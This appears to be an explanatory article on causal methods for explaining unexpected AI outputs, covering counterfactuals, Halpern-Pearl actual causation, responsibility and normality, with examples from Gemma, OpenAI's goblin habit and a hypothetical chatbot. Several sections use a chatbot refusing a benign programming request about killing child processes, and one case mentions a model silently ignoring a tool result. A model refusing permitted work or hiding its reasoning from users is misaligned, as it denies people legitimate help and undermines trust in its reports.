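# Causal explanation methods for unexpected outputs of AI models

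## What it means to ask why a model produced an unexpected output

A causal explanation of an AI model's output identifies the facts that, had they been different, would have changed the output. People mostly want such an explanation when a model does something unexpected, such as giving a wrong answer to an easy question. Many facts about the input, the network or its training could seem to be the reason. Causal explanation methods provide criteria for deciding which of those facts are causes and which cause to put first. These methods draw on philosophers' work on why-questions, the mathematics of cause and effect, and interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks.

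*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model from Google, made when asked to explain a 50-line JavaScript rain animation. The script contains a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down, and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, because rounding gives 0 to 9 and the addition shifts everything up by 2. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 samples. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

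A candidate explanation is a fact, or a small set of facts, offered as the reason for an output. Here it is the fact that the parameters are named max and min. Renaming them is an intervention, which means the experimenter sets something to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. The claim that Gemma would have given the right range had the names been a and b is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had some fact been different. Because a language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, it matters whether a counterfactual describes what the output would have been or only what it might have been, a distinction Beckers (2026) discusses in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. The randomness also means that comparing one answer before the edit with one after it would prove little, so Karvonen and colleagues,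 whose automated pipeline found the case, drew 30 responses to each version of the prompt. A second model then applied the same yes/no test to each response, checking whether it treated max as the upper bound of the output. The behaviour rate, which is the share of responses that show the behaviour, fell from 87% to 3% after the renaming.

### Why this rather than that

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) starts from the finding, common to philosophy and psychology, that people who ask why P happened usually mean why P happened rather than Q, where Q, the foil, is what they expected. In the randomNum case, "Why did Gemma put the range at 2 to 9?" is short for "Why did Gemma put the range at 2 to 9 rather than 2 to 11?" Askers often leave the foil unspoken, so whoever answers has to infer it from the situation, and a wrong guess produces a useless answer. Miller retells the story of the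 bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This answers "why banks rather than shops?" but not "why rob anything?"

A foil also makes the answer shorter. Miller's toy example is a program that labels arthropods from five features. A bee has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings; a fly has the same legs and eyes, no stinger and two wings. All five features are causes of the label "bee", since changing any one of them would remove it. But an explanation of why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly" needs only the stinger and the wings. This follows the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, under which an explanation of why P rather than Q names something that caused P and that has no counterpart among the events leading up to Q's failure to happen. Miller turns this into pairs of a feature's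 actual value and the value that would have favoured the foil, such as (four wings, two wings). In the randomNum case, the pair is (the names max and min, the names a and b).

The philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" merely means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary why-question about a longer fact. Lipton replied that explaining the longer fact would require full accounts of both P and not-Q, which is more than the asker wants. In Miller's example, someone who knows only how many wings a creature has can still say why it is a bee rather than a fly. That seems right as a description of what satisfies people, but if only the wings change from four to two, the toy program outputs "unknown" rather than "fly", because no creature in its table has two wings and a stinger. A difference that satisfies the asker may therefore not be enough to produce the foil, and Miller's formal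 result guarantees the foil only when the differences change together.

A second form of contrastive question is about two outputs that both occurred: why did the model produce this output here, but that output there? Miller calls the event used for comparison a surrogate, since it stands in for an imagined foil. Karvonen and colleagues' renaming experiment turns a "rather than" question into one of this kind, because there are sets of answers to both prompts and the difference between the prompts is known.

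### Three senses of "unexpected"

An output can be unexpected because it is improbable under the model's own sampling, because it contradicts what the asker believed, or because it goes against what the developer intended. An output can easily be unexpected in one of these senses but not in another. Gemma's mistake about randomNum has a probability of 87%, and it surprises only a reader who has traced the arithmetic or trusted the model to do so. Under the original names, the correct range is the improbable output, but nobody would ask why the model produced it.

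Karvonen and colleagues look for outputs that would surprise a reader. A model rates how unexpected each behaviour is from 1 to 5, and they discard any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of samples, because rare behaviours are hard to tell from sampling noise. This excludes rare outputs, however alarming. For an output that appears once in a thousand samples, part of the answer to "why?" may be chance, and there is no obvious equivalent of a prompt edit that explains a behaviour occurring in 87% of samples.

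OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a good example of an output that went against the developer's intention. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and later models kept using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Nobody at OpenAI had meant to train this. By GPT-5.5, the staff knew the habit well, so it no longer contradicted their beliefs about the models, but it was still unwanted and they still needed to find its cause. An expectation in this sense is a standard for the output, and a person can hold that standard while fully predicting that the output will fail to meet it.

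### A causal model with three variables

Most work on this subject uses structural causal models to define precisely what "would have been different" means. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* is the usual starting point. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of its exogenous variables, and these values are called the context. Each remaining variable, called endogenous, has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. In a deterministic model without loops, the context and the equations together determine the value of every variable.

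The standard example is a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, ML be 1 if someone drops a lit match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, ML), as in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011). An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting ML to 0 in this model gives F = L, so the forest burns exactly when lightning strikes.

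The randomNum case calls for a different equation. Karvonen and colleagues tested the two names separately as well as together:

| First parameter | Second parameter | Samples that misstate the range |
|---|---|---|
| max | min | 87% |
| a | min | about 17% |
| max | offset | about 7% |
| a | b | about 3% |

Let A be 1 if the first parameter's name is max, B be 1 if the second parameter's name is min, and E be 1 if at least half of the samples contain the error. The results fit E = min(A, B), which means E is 1 only when both names are present. The outside variable is whatever the script's author typed. In the actual context, it makes A and B both 1, so E is 1. An intervention that sets A to 0 leaves B at 1, because nothing in the model connects B to A, and E becomes min(0, 1) = 0.

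The three-variable causal model is crude because a variable with two values cannot express how much a name influences the output. The error rate was 57% with the names upper and lower, and 20% with range and offset. The choice of variables also limits which causes can be considered. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) points out that a forest-fire model with no variable for unattended campfires does not allow anyone to consider a campfire as a cause. Likewise, the error rate dropped to 43% when the researchers explicitly told Gemma to look for bugs, so the absence of that instruction made a difference, but the three-variable model does not include it. According to the same paper, disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model.

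### Prompt, computation, training

The causes in the randomNum example are all in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately consider only causes of this kind. They set aside the network's internal computation and the training data, and their explanations are claims about behaviour that can be tested by editing the prompt. Looking for causes in the prompt, the internal computation or the training data answers a different question in each case.

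Finding a cause in the prompt shows what about the input made the difference, which a user needs to know to get a better answer. Finding a cause in the internal computation shows the steps by which the network got from that input to that output. Karvonen and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work by Fraser-Taliente and others, in which a model answered a problem correctly and ignored a calculator tool's wrong answer without saying so. The proposed explanation is that the model had already computed the answer while reading the problem and relied on that result. Finding a cause in training shows why the model responds this way to inputs of this kind at all. In another case from the same work, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The proposed cause was malformed training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

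The goblin case shows that a prompt may explain only part of a pattern in a model's outputs. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text) called for playful language. OpenAI found that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The prompt therefore explained much of where the goblins clustered, but not why they also appeared without it. OpenAI then compared outputs from training and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. As training went on, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread from the rewarded setting to the rest. The evidence is strong, but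 it does not include the cleanest test, which would be to train a second model identically except for that reward.

A plausible training cause for the randomNum output is that Gemma was trained on a great deal of code, in which a parameter named max is usually a maximum. The renaming experiment does not test this guess. It shows that the names affect the output, but not how Gemma became sensitive to them.

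### Why readable weights do not settle the matter

Gemma's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can follow every multiplication that leads to the wrong range. Yet Karvonen and colleagues describe the true causes of a model's behaviour as usually unknown. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, approach this puzzle by imagining brain scientists who can record and alter neural activity without limit. Many philosophers and scientists have argued that these scientists would still be far from understanding thought. Researchers who study artificial networks often already have this kind of access, limited only by computing power.

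In one sense, the causal structure of a network is completely known. An equation determines each unit's activation from earlier activations, so the network is itself a structural causal model with an enormous number of variables. But people still lack a model whose variables they can use. For example, a programmer can act on the concept "this name suggests an upper bound", but no unit in the network is labeled with it.

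Researchers connect the two levels through causal abstraction. A high-level description of a network is causally correct, in the formulation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), if interventions on the description produce the same effects as interventions on the network. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the simpler model, i is an intervention on the network, ω translates i into an intervention on H, and τ translates states of the network into states of H. Running the altered network and then translating the result must give the same answer as running the simpler model under the translated intervention. In the worked example, H is a small circuit with a variable, B₁, that is 1 when the first two inputs match. The network that implements the circuit has thirteen variables, none of which is B₁. The value of B₁ corresponds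 to whether two hidden units have equal activations, which nobody would notice without first having the circuit in mind.

According to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), researchers usually look for such a correspondence by proposing a high-level model and then checking whether the network implements it. This check can be too easy to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them may be arbitrarily complicated. Under such translations, language models with random weights agreed perfectly with an algorithm for picking the right person's name to complete a sentence, even though the models could not do the task. Requiring the translation to be linear blocks these trivial matches, but the result then depends on an assumption about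 how networks encode information. So the weights alone do not determine which concepts caused an output. A structure such as E = min(A, B) is a hypothesis that only interventions can support.

### Finding causes and choosing among them

Even if the structure were known, a long list of causes would remain. Miller takes an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which a barn catches fire after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The hay was also dry, the air contained oxygen, and the barn had no sprinklers. All of these are actual causes, meaning facts that brought about this particular fire, as opposed to kinds of fact that tend to bring about fires. Asked why the barn caught fire, nearly everyone would mention only the cigarette.

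Explaining an unexpected output involves finding which candidate explanations are causes and choosing which cause to report first. Once the causal model and the context are fixed, the causes are the same no matter who is asking, but the choice of which to report first depends heavily on the asker. The second part of *Causes and Explanations* defines explanation relative to what a person already knows, so a fact may explain an event to one person and not to another. Gemma's developer will want to know that the model relied on names over arithmetic. The author of the script might learn more from being told that max is a poor name for a number that is not the maximum.

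Miller lists abnormality and the asker's state of knowledge among the criteria people use to choose a cause, and both can draw attention to a fact that had no effect on the output. A reader of the randomNum transcript might well focus on the rain animation because it is an unusual setting for a question about number ranges. When Karvonen and colleagues removed all the animation code and gave Gemma only the function, it still answered wrongly 93% of the time.

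## Explanations as minimal sets of actual causes

Gemma still gives the wrong range without the rain animation, so the animation fails the simplest test for a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* bases its account of explanation on a refined version of that test. It treats an explanation as a fact that the asker does not know for certain but that, if true, would be an actual cause of the event regardless of what else the asker is unsure about.

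The case for this standard is strong. Explanations run in one direction, so the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow but not the other way round. Probability alone cannot capture this direction. A falling barometer raises the probability of rain, but forcing the needle up would not stop the rain. Definitions that use only probability also accept explanations that contain irrelevant facts. Under the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's definition, once an event has any explanation, the event itself combined with almost any other uncertain fact also explains it, with the highest possible score.

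The condition about the asker's uncertainty matters just as much. Suppose a forest burns down only if two arsonists both drop matches. Naming only one leaves out a cause the asker may not know about. A full explanation names both, so it does not depend on facts the asker still lacks. It must also tell the asker something new. If the asker already knows that a man with lung cancer worked with asbestos for years, repeating that fact adds nothing, but describing how asbestos is connected to cancer may be informative.

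### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot, "How do I kill the child process and execute the parent again?" and it unexpectedly refuses. Suppose that, ignoring the randomness of sampling, it refuses every request that contains "kill the child" or "execute the parent". Let A be 1 if the first phrase is present, B be 1 if the second is present, and R be 1 if the model refuses. Then R = max(A, B), and all three variables are 1 for this request.

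Under the but-for test used in law, one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Deleting "kill the child" gives R = max(0, 1) = 1, so the model still refuses. Deleting only "execute the parent" gives the same result. Neither phrase passes the test, even though the model would have answered if both were deleted. An engineer who edited one phrase at a time would wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference.

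The but-for test fails when an outcome has a backup cause that would have produced it anyway. The randomNum case does not have this problem. Its equation was E = min(A, B), so changing either parameter name removed the error, and each name passes the test.

### Holding other facts at their actual values

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. Under this modified definition, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a given causal model and context, if it meets three conditions:

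- The facts and the outcome both hold in that context.
- There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set of other variables W, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values w would remove the outcome. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- The set is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it meets the conditions above.

When W is empty, the middle condition is the ordinary but-for test. Minimality excludes irrelevant facts. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

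In the refusal example, A = 1 is not an actual cause by itself, because setting A to 0 leaves the refusal in place whether or not B is held at its actual value of 1. The same is true of B = 1. The refusal goes away (R = 0) only when both are set to 0, so the actual cause is the pair. Halpern calls each phrase "part of a cause". According to *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023), he has also suggested reading an actual cause as a complete cause and each part of it as a cause, which is closer to how people talk.

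The older definitions allow W to take values it does not actually have. Under them, setting B to 0 makes the refusal depend on A, so A = 1 counts as a cause by itself. Halpern grants that this is arguably a point in their favour. However, the same freedom produces strange causes in other cases. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets no votes, the older definitions count the two people who voted for the loser as causes of the victory. This is because if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the vote would have been 9–2–8, and if one of the loser's supporters had then done the same, the result would have been a tie. The modified definition does not count them as causes, because the eight switches never happened.

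Holding variables at their actual values matters most when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. A chatbot could have the same structure if a filter searched each request for "kill the child" and looked for "execute the parent" only when it had not found the first phrase. F₁ is 1 if the filter finds "kill the child", and F₂ is 1 if it finds "execute the parent". When both phrases are present, F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0, because the second search never runs. Setting A to 0 while holding F₂ at 0 removes the refusal, so "kill the child" is an actual cause by itself. "Execute the parent" is not part of any actual cause, because deleting it changes nothing in the filter.

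This filter refuses exactly the same requests as the original rule, so nobody could tell the two apart by editing prompts, yet their refusals have different actual causes. Halpern regards this sensitivity as an advantage because someone who includes the mechanism in the causal model presumably cares about it. That is reasonable, but it means that a claim about the actual cause of a refusal can go beyond what editing prompts could establish.

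### From causes to explanations

Whether something is an actual cause depends on all the facts, but an explanation is for someone who knows only some of them. Suppose an engineer knows the refusal rule and sees in a log that the model refused, but privacy settings hide the request. The engineer considers three contexts possible, which form the set K: the request contained both "kill the child" and "execute the parent", only the first phrase, or only the second.

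Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give the current definition of an explanation. A set of facts X = x explains φ relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- Causal relevance: in every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, at least one of the facts is part of an actual cause of φ.
- Sufficiency: in every context in K, setting X to x makes φ true.
- Minimality: no smaller part of X = x is both relevant and sufficient.
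- Possibility: X = x and φ both hold in at least one context in K.

A fifth condition, non-triviality, excludes what the asker already knows. It requires X = x to be false in at least one context the asker still considers possible after learning of φ. Halpern and Pearl originally made this part of the definition, but *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) treat it as an extra condition that makes an explanation "nontrivial". Both works also note that relevance and sufficiency can conflict, because it may take several facts to guarantee the outcome in every context, and some of those facts may have caused nothing in a particular one. Relevance therefore requires only that one of the facts be part of a cause.

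"Kill the child" meets every condition. When it is the only phrase present, it is a but-for cause, and when both are present, it is part of the actual cause. Adding it to the request guarantees a refusal in all three contexts. It is a single fact, so it is minimal. It is present in two of the contexts and absent from the third, so the engineer would learn something from it. "Execute the parent" qualifies for the same reasons. The two phrases together are relevant and sufficient, but not minimal, because either phrase alone meets both conditions. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) reaches the same result for two arsonists and the same three contexts, using an older definition of cause.

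So in the refusal case the actual cause is the pair, but each phrase is an explanation by itself. In the randomNum case it is the other way round, if K includes every combination of the two original names and their neutral replacements:

| | Refusal, R = max(A, B) | Wrong range, E = min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual causes | both phrases together | each name separately |
| Explanations | each phrase separately | both names together |

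The reversal occurs because removing a cause would have prevented the outcome, while an explanation has to guarantee the outcome. In practice, if the engineer tells the programmer that the model refused because of "kill the child", the programmer will delete the phrase, try again and get another refusal.

Non-triviality also fits many questions about AI models poorly, because the person asking can usually see the whole prompt. K then contains only one context, and no fact about the prompt would be new to them. They are missing the rule that connects the prompt to the output. Halpern and Pearl have a more general definition in which an explanation can also describe the causal model. Chockler and Halpern omit non-triviality when they apply the definition to image classifiers. In one of their examples, K consists of an image and all versions of it with parts covered up, and the explanation has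 to hold across these inputs. K could similarly consist of a prompt and its edited versions.

A more serious difficulty is that several explanations can satisfy the definition, which does not rank them. "Kill the child" and "execute the parent" tie, for example. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a photo that a classifier labels "cat", where the ears and nose may be one explanation, the tail and hind paws another, and the front paws and fur a third. They compare their definition with one that Mothilal and colleagues proposed in 2021, which requires that some part of the explanation be a complete actual cause in every context. Under that definition, the combination of all three groups is the only explanation, which Chockler and Halpern find unreasonable. They seem right about the cat photo, since any one of the groups is a good answer. But the combination is more useful to the programmer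 because it lists everything that has to be removed.

### Degree of responsibility

One way to rank the candidates is by how close each came to being decisive. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) introduced a degree of responsibility for this purpose. A fact's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that fact. It is 0 if the fact is neither a cause nor part of one.

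In the refusal example, the outcome depends on "kill the child" once "execute the parent" is removed. That is one change, so k = 1 and the degree of responsibility is 1/2, as it is for the other phrase. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one voter, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

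The measure does give different scores to causes that play different roles. Suppose the chatbot looks for the two phrases only because its system prompt tells it to be strict. Removing that instruction alone would prevent the refusal, so the instruction gets 1 and the phrases stay at 1/2. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) shows that the calculation needs only a model's inputs and outputs. In its example, a classifier with four binary features gives the label 0. Flipping the first feature changes the label, so that feature gets 1. Flipping the second changes the label only if the third and fourth are flipped too, so it gets 1/3, assuming no smaller set of flips would work.

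Bertossi also applies responsibility to faults inside a system. In a small example circuit, an And-gate feeds into an Or-gate whose other input is 1, so the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. A fault in the Or-gate would explain this, while a fault in the And-gate alone would not, because a working Or-gate would still output 1. The Or-gate therefore gets a responsibility of 1 and the And-gate 0. A developer wants similar information when a model misbehaves, but this method requires a list of components and a specification of what each should do, and a neural network comes with neither.

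A phrase's responsibility falls as more changes are needed to make the outcome depend on it. If a request contained ten phrases that each triggered a refusal, every one would get 1/10, and none would look important. Responsibility also doesn't account for how likely each phrase was to be in the request. *Responsibility and Blame* therefore defines a degree of blame, which is the average responsibility over the contexts that someone considers possible, weighted by their probability. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the hidden request contained only "kill the child", a 20% chance that it contained only "execute the parent", and a 20% chance that it contained both. The blame for "kill the child" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.7, and for "execute the parent" it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.3. The more likely phrase gets more blame, even though the two have equal responsibility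 when both are present.

### Partial explanations and explanatory power

Few facts about a real model would guarantee an output in every context. In an example from *Causes and Explanations*, Victoria comes home with a tan after a holiday in the Canary Islands. People would accept the holiday as the explanation, but it fails the strict definition because it might have been cloudy there and she might have gone to a tanning salon. If there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given that she went and is tanned, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. Chockler and Halpern now use two numbers. The first, α, is the probability that the candidate is part of a cause, given that it and the outcome both occurred. The second, β, is the probability that putting the candidate in place would produce the outcome.

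Halpern and Pearl also define the explanatory power of a candidate explanation. It is the probability, given the candidate, that the outcome occurs and the candidate is a cause of it, based on what the asker believed before learning of the outcome. The presence of oxygen has almost no power to explain a forest fire, because oxygen is nearly always present and fires are rare.

To see how these measures rank candidates, suppose the chatbot refuses every request that contains "execute the parent". It also refuses requests that contain "kill the child", unless they include a block of code, which makes the technical meaning obvious. The engineer treats 100 past requests as equally likely to be the hidden one. Of these, 40 contain only "kill the child", 20 contain only "execute the parent", 10 contain "kill the child" and code, 5 contain both phrases and code, and 25 contain none of these. The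 model refuses 65 of them.

| | "kill the child" | "execute the parent" | "kill the child" and no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, given a refusal | 45/65 ≈ 0.69 | 25/65 ≈ 0.38 | 40/65 ≈ 0.62 |
| α | 40/45 ≈ 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| β | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanatory power | 40/55 ≈ 0.73 | 1 | 1 |

Gärdenfors equated explanatory power with the probability of the outcome given the candidate explanation. His measure would give "kill the child" 45/55, or about 0.82, because it includes the five refusals that "execute the parent" caused. Halpern and Pearl's measure counts only cases where the candidate caused the outcome, so it excludes those five refusals and gives a falling barometer no power to explain rain.

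The strict test would have rejected "kill the child" here. The partial measures keep it and show how far it falls short, but "execute the parent" scores higher on all of them except probability. Adding "no code" turns "kill the child" into a full explanation but makes it less probable, because a more specific claim is true in fewer contexts. Halpern and Pearl say they have no way to resolve this tension. An engineer who wants to guess what happened in this one case could multiply probability by α to get the chance that a phrase caused the refusal, which is 0.62 for "kill the child" and 0.38 for "execute the parent". For finding which phrase reliably produces refusals, β is the better measure, and it ranks "execute the parent" first.

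The scores also depend on how common the outcome is. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that detects brain tumours in scans. Nearly all scans from the general population are clear, so a single pixel can score very well as an explanation of "no tumour", because the classifier would give that label for almost any value of the pixel. They propose using scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The same problem would arise for a chatbot that answers 99% of requests, where nearly any fact about a request would have a β of about 0.99 as an explanation of why the chatbot answered.

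### The cost of an exact search

Finding all the minimal sets means trying combinations of facts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts. A request with 20 phrases has 1,048,575 possible sets of phrases to delete. With 30 responses to each version, as in the randomNum experiment, testing them all would take more than 31 million responses. Deleting only single phrases and pairs would take 210 versions and 6,300 responses. That would find the cause of the two-phrase refusal but miss the cause of a refusal with three independent triggers.

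Halpern proves that checking whether a single given fact is an actual cause is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The problem is even harder under older definitions of actual cause. Bertossi notes that computing responsibility is intractable even when every feature has only two values. In practice, researchers use approximations, such as sampling some of the combinations.

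Chockler and Halpern argue that existing tools for image classifiers approximate exact explanations very closely for all but very convoluted inputs. These tools rank the pixels by importance and then build an explanation greedily from the ranking. However, this approach does not work for explaining why something is absent. A tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so no pixel matters more than another to the label "no tumour", and the pixels cannot be ranked.

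Language models can raise the same problem. If a model unexpectedly answers a dangerous request under the rule R = max(A, B), the explanation for why it did not refuse is that both phrases were missing. With fifty triggers, the explanation would be a list of fifty missing phrases. Chockler and Halpern suggest narrowing K to the most suspicious regions of the scan, as a radiologist would when explaining a diagnosis to a colleague. For a chatbot, that would mean considering only the triggers people would expect in such a request.

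### What was enough and what would have changed it

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (explainable AI), argues that people need different kinds of explanation for different purposes. A sufficient explanation identifies conditions that guarantee an output, while a counterfactual explanation identifies changes that would have produced a different one. Beckers wants both to guide action safely, which he thinks requires them to include the variables that nobody may interfere with.

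Beckers gives the example of a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. If the bank says that this income and deposit are sufficient, the applicant may feel free to spend 20,000 of the savings, and the bank will then refuse the loan. Beckers calls the income and deposit weakly sufficient because they guarantee the loan only if nobody intervenes on anything else. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient because they guarantee the loan whatever happens to the other variables. He also defines an intermediate notion, strong sufficiency, in which the explanation lists the variables to leave alone. The bank should have said that the income and deposit are enough provided the applicant does not touch the savings.

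Counterfactual explanations need the same care. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 does not qualify. An income of just over 100,000 would be enough if savings stayed fixed, but just over 85,000 would be enough if savings rose with income as they usually do. Both statements are correct, but either could mislead an applicant who did not know which assumption the bank made about savings.

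Beckers defines an actual cause as part of a good sufficient explanation, and requires that some other value of the same variable would not have served at least as well. In his example, a fire sets off sprinklers, which put it out before the building burns down. The fire and the working sprinklers are sufficient for the building to survive. But without the fire, the building would have survived even without sprinklers, so the fire doesn't count as a cause of its survival, which seems right.

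In the refusal example, each phrase is a sufficient explanation by itself. The counterfactual explanation is that both phrases were present rather than neither, so the programmer would have to delete both to prevent the refusal. Beckers also counts each phrase as an actual cause by itself, while Halpern's modified definition does not. However, Beckers proves that his good counterfactual explanations correspond exactly to the dependence that Halpern's modified definition requires of an actual cause, so Halpern's cause of the refusal is Beckers's counterfactual explanation of it. Beckers's terms make it easier to distinguish a fact that was enough for the refusal from one whose removal would have prevented it.

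Many of the finer distinctions disappear when someone explains an output by editing the prompt. Deleting "kill the child" does not affect whether "execute the parent" is present, so the example is a two-layer causal model, in which input features affect only the output. Beckers proves that weak, strong and direct sufficiency are equivalent in such models, and that it makes no difference which other variables one holds at their actual values. Chockler and Halpern add that sufficiency then guarantees causal relevance, as long as some change to the input would remove the output. The distinctions matter again when one variable affects another. This happens between the layers of a network and when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, since changing an early step of the reasoning can alter all the later ones.

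## Favouring abnormal causes

Suppose lightning strikes a forest and starts a fire. The fire also needs oxygen, so the equation is F = min(L, O), where F is 1 if there is a fire, L is 1 if lightning strikes, and O is 1 if the air contains oxygen. Removing either the lightning or the oxygen would have prevented the fire, so both are actual causes with a degree of responsibility of 1. But almost everyone would say that the lightning caused the fire.

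In 1986, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller suggested that people favour abnormal causes because a cause must be an event that could easily have been otherwise. A forest always has oxygen but has no lightning on nearly every day of the year, so mentioning the lightning shows what was different on the day of a fire. Nobody could remove the oxygen to prevent the next fire. Similarly, an engineer who asks why a chatbot refused one request in a thousand learns little from a fact that is true of all thousand, even if changing that fact would have prevented the refusal.

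### Normal by frequency and normal by rule

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, distinguish statistical norms from prescriptive norms. A sunny winter in Oregon violates a statistical norm, because winters there are usually cloudy. Police officers who deny a suspect's rights violate a prescriptive norm, even where officers do it all the time.

In one experiment, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, though both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem, but were significantly less likely to say so when the story allowed professors to take pens too. Professors took pens just as often in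 both versions, so the rule made the difference. In another study, assistants never took pens although they were allowed to, and professors always did although they weren't. Participants still tended to name the professor, so the rule mattered more than the frequency.

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) add both kinds of norm to structural causal models. They start from cases that have the same equations but seem to call for different judgements. In one example, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. Their death depends on the weather and on the neighbour in the same way, but some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, while others also count the neighbour's neglect.

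Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to rank possible worlds by how normal they are, where a possible world gives a value to every variable. The equations stay the same, and the ranking determines how good a cause each fact is. A world without lightning is more normal than a world without oxygen, so lightning is the better cause of the fire. People who agree on the equations can still disagree about the cause in the flowers example, because someone who thinks neighbours ought to water each other's plants ranks the worlds differently from someone who doesn't. On this account, causation comes in degrees, and "the" cause of an event is the best of its causes.

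Halpern and Hitchcock let others decide what should count as normal. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) accepts that normality affects causal judgements but represents norms separately from probabilities. This separation is useful for explaining a chatbot's outputs, because a faulty system prompt that accompanies every request is normal by frequency but abnormal by rule, and a single ranking can reflect only one of these.

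### When people prefer the normal cause

*Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) proposes that people judge causes by imagining alternative scenarios at random, and that normal scenarios come to mind more often. When lightning starts a forest fire, people therefore often imagine the forest without lightning, where there is no fire, but rarely imagine it without oxygen.

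This account also covers cases where the normality of one cause affects how people judge another. In one experiment, Alex wins a game only if a coin lands heads and the total of two dice is above a threshold. The coin lands heads and the dice total 12. Participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the threshold was 11 than when it was 2. The coin was fair in both versions, and only the chance of the dice beating the threshold differed. The effect disappeared when either the coin or the dice alone was enough to win.

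Icard and colleagues used the sampling account to predict that people would see an abnormal event as less of a cause when either of two causes would have been enough, and two experiments confirmed this. The rule "prefer the abnormal cause" therefore describes how people judge the forest fire, which needs both causes, but not how they would judge a refusal that either of two phrases triggers.

In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025) quantify the preference for abnormal causes with a model that generates many variants of what happened. In each variant, a cause keeps its actual value with a probability of 0.7. Otherwise, it takes a random value, drawn according to how common each value is. A cause's score is its correlation with the outcome across the variants.

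If lightning occurs on 1% of days and oxygen is present 99.9% of the time, lightning scores more than 0.99 and oxygen about 0.03. Another example is the chatbot that refuses any request containing "kill the child" or "execute the parent". If half of the requests it gets contain the first phrase and 1% contain the second, then for a request that contains both, "kill the child" scores about 0.51 and "execute the parent" about 0.33, so the more common phrase is the better cause.

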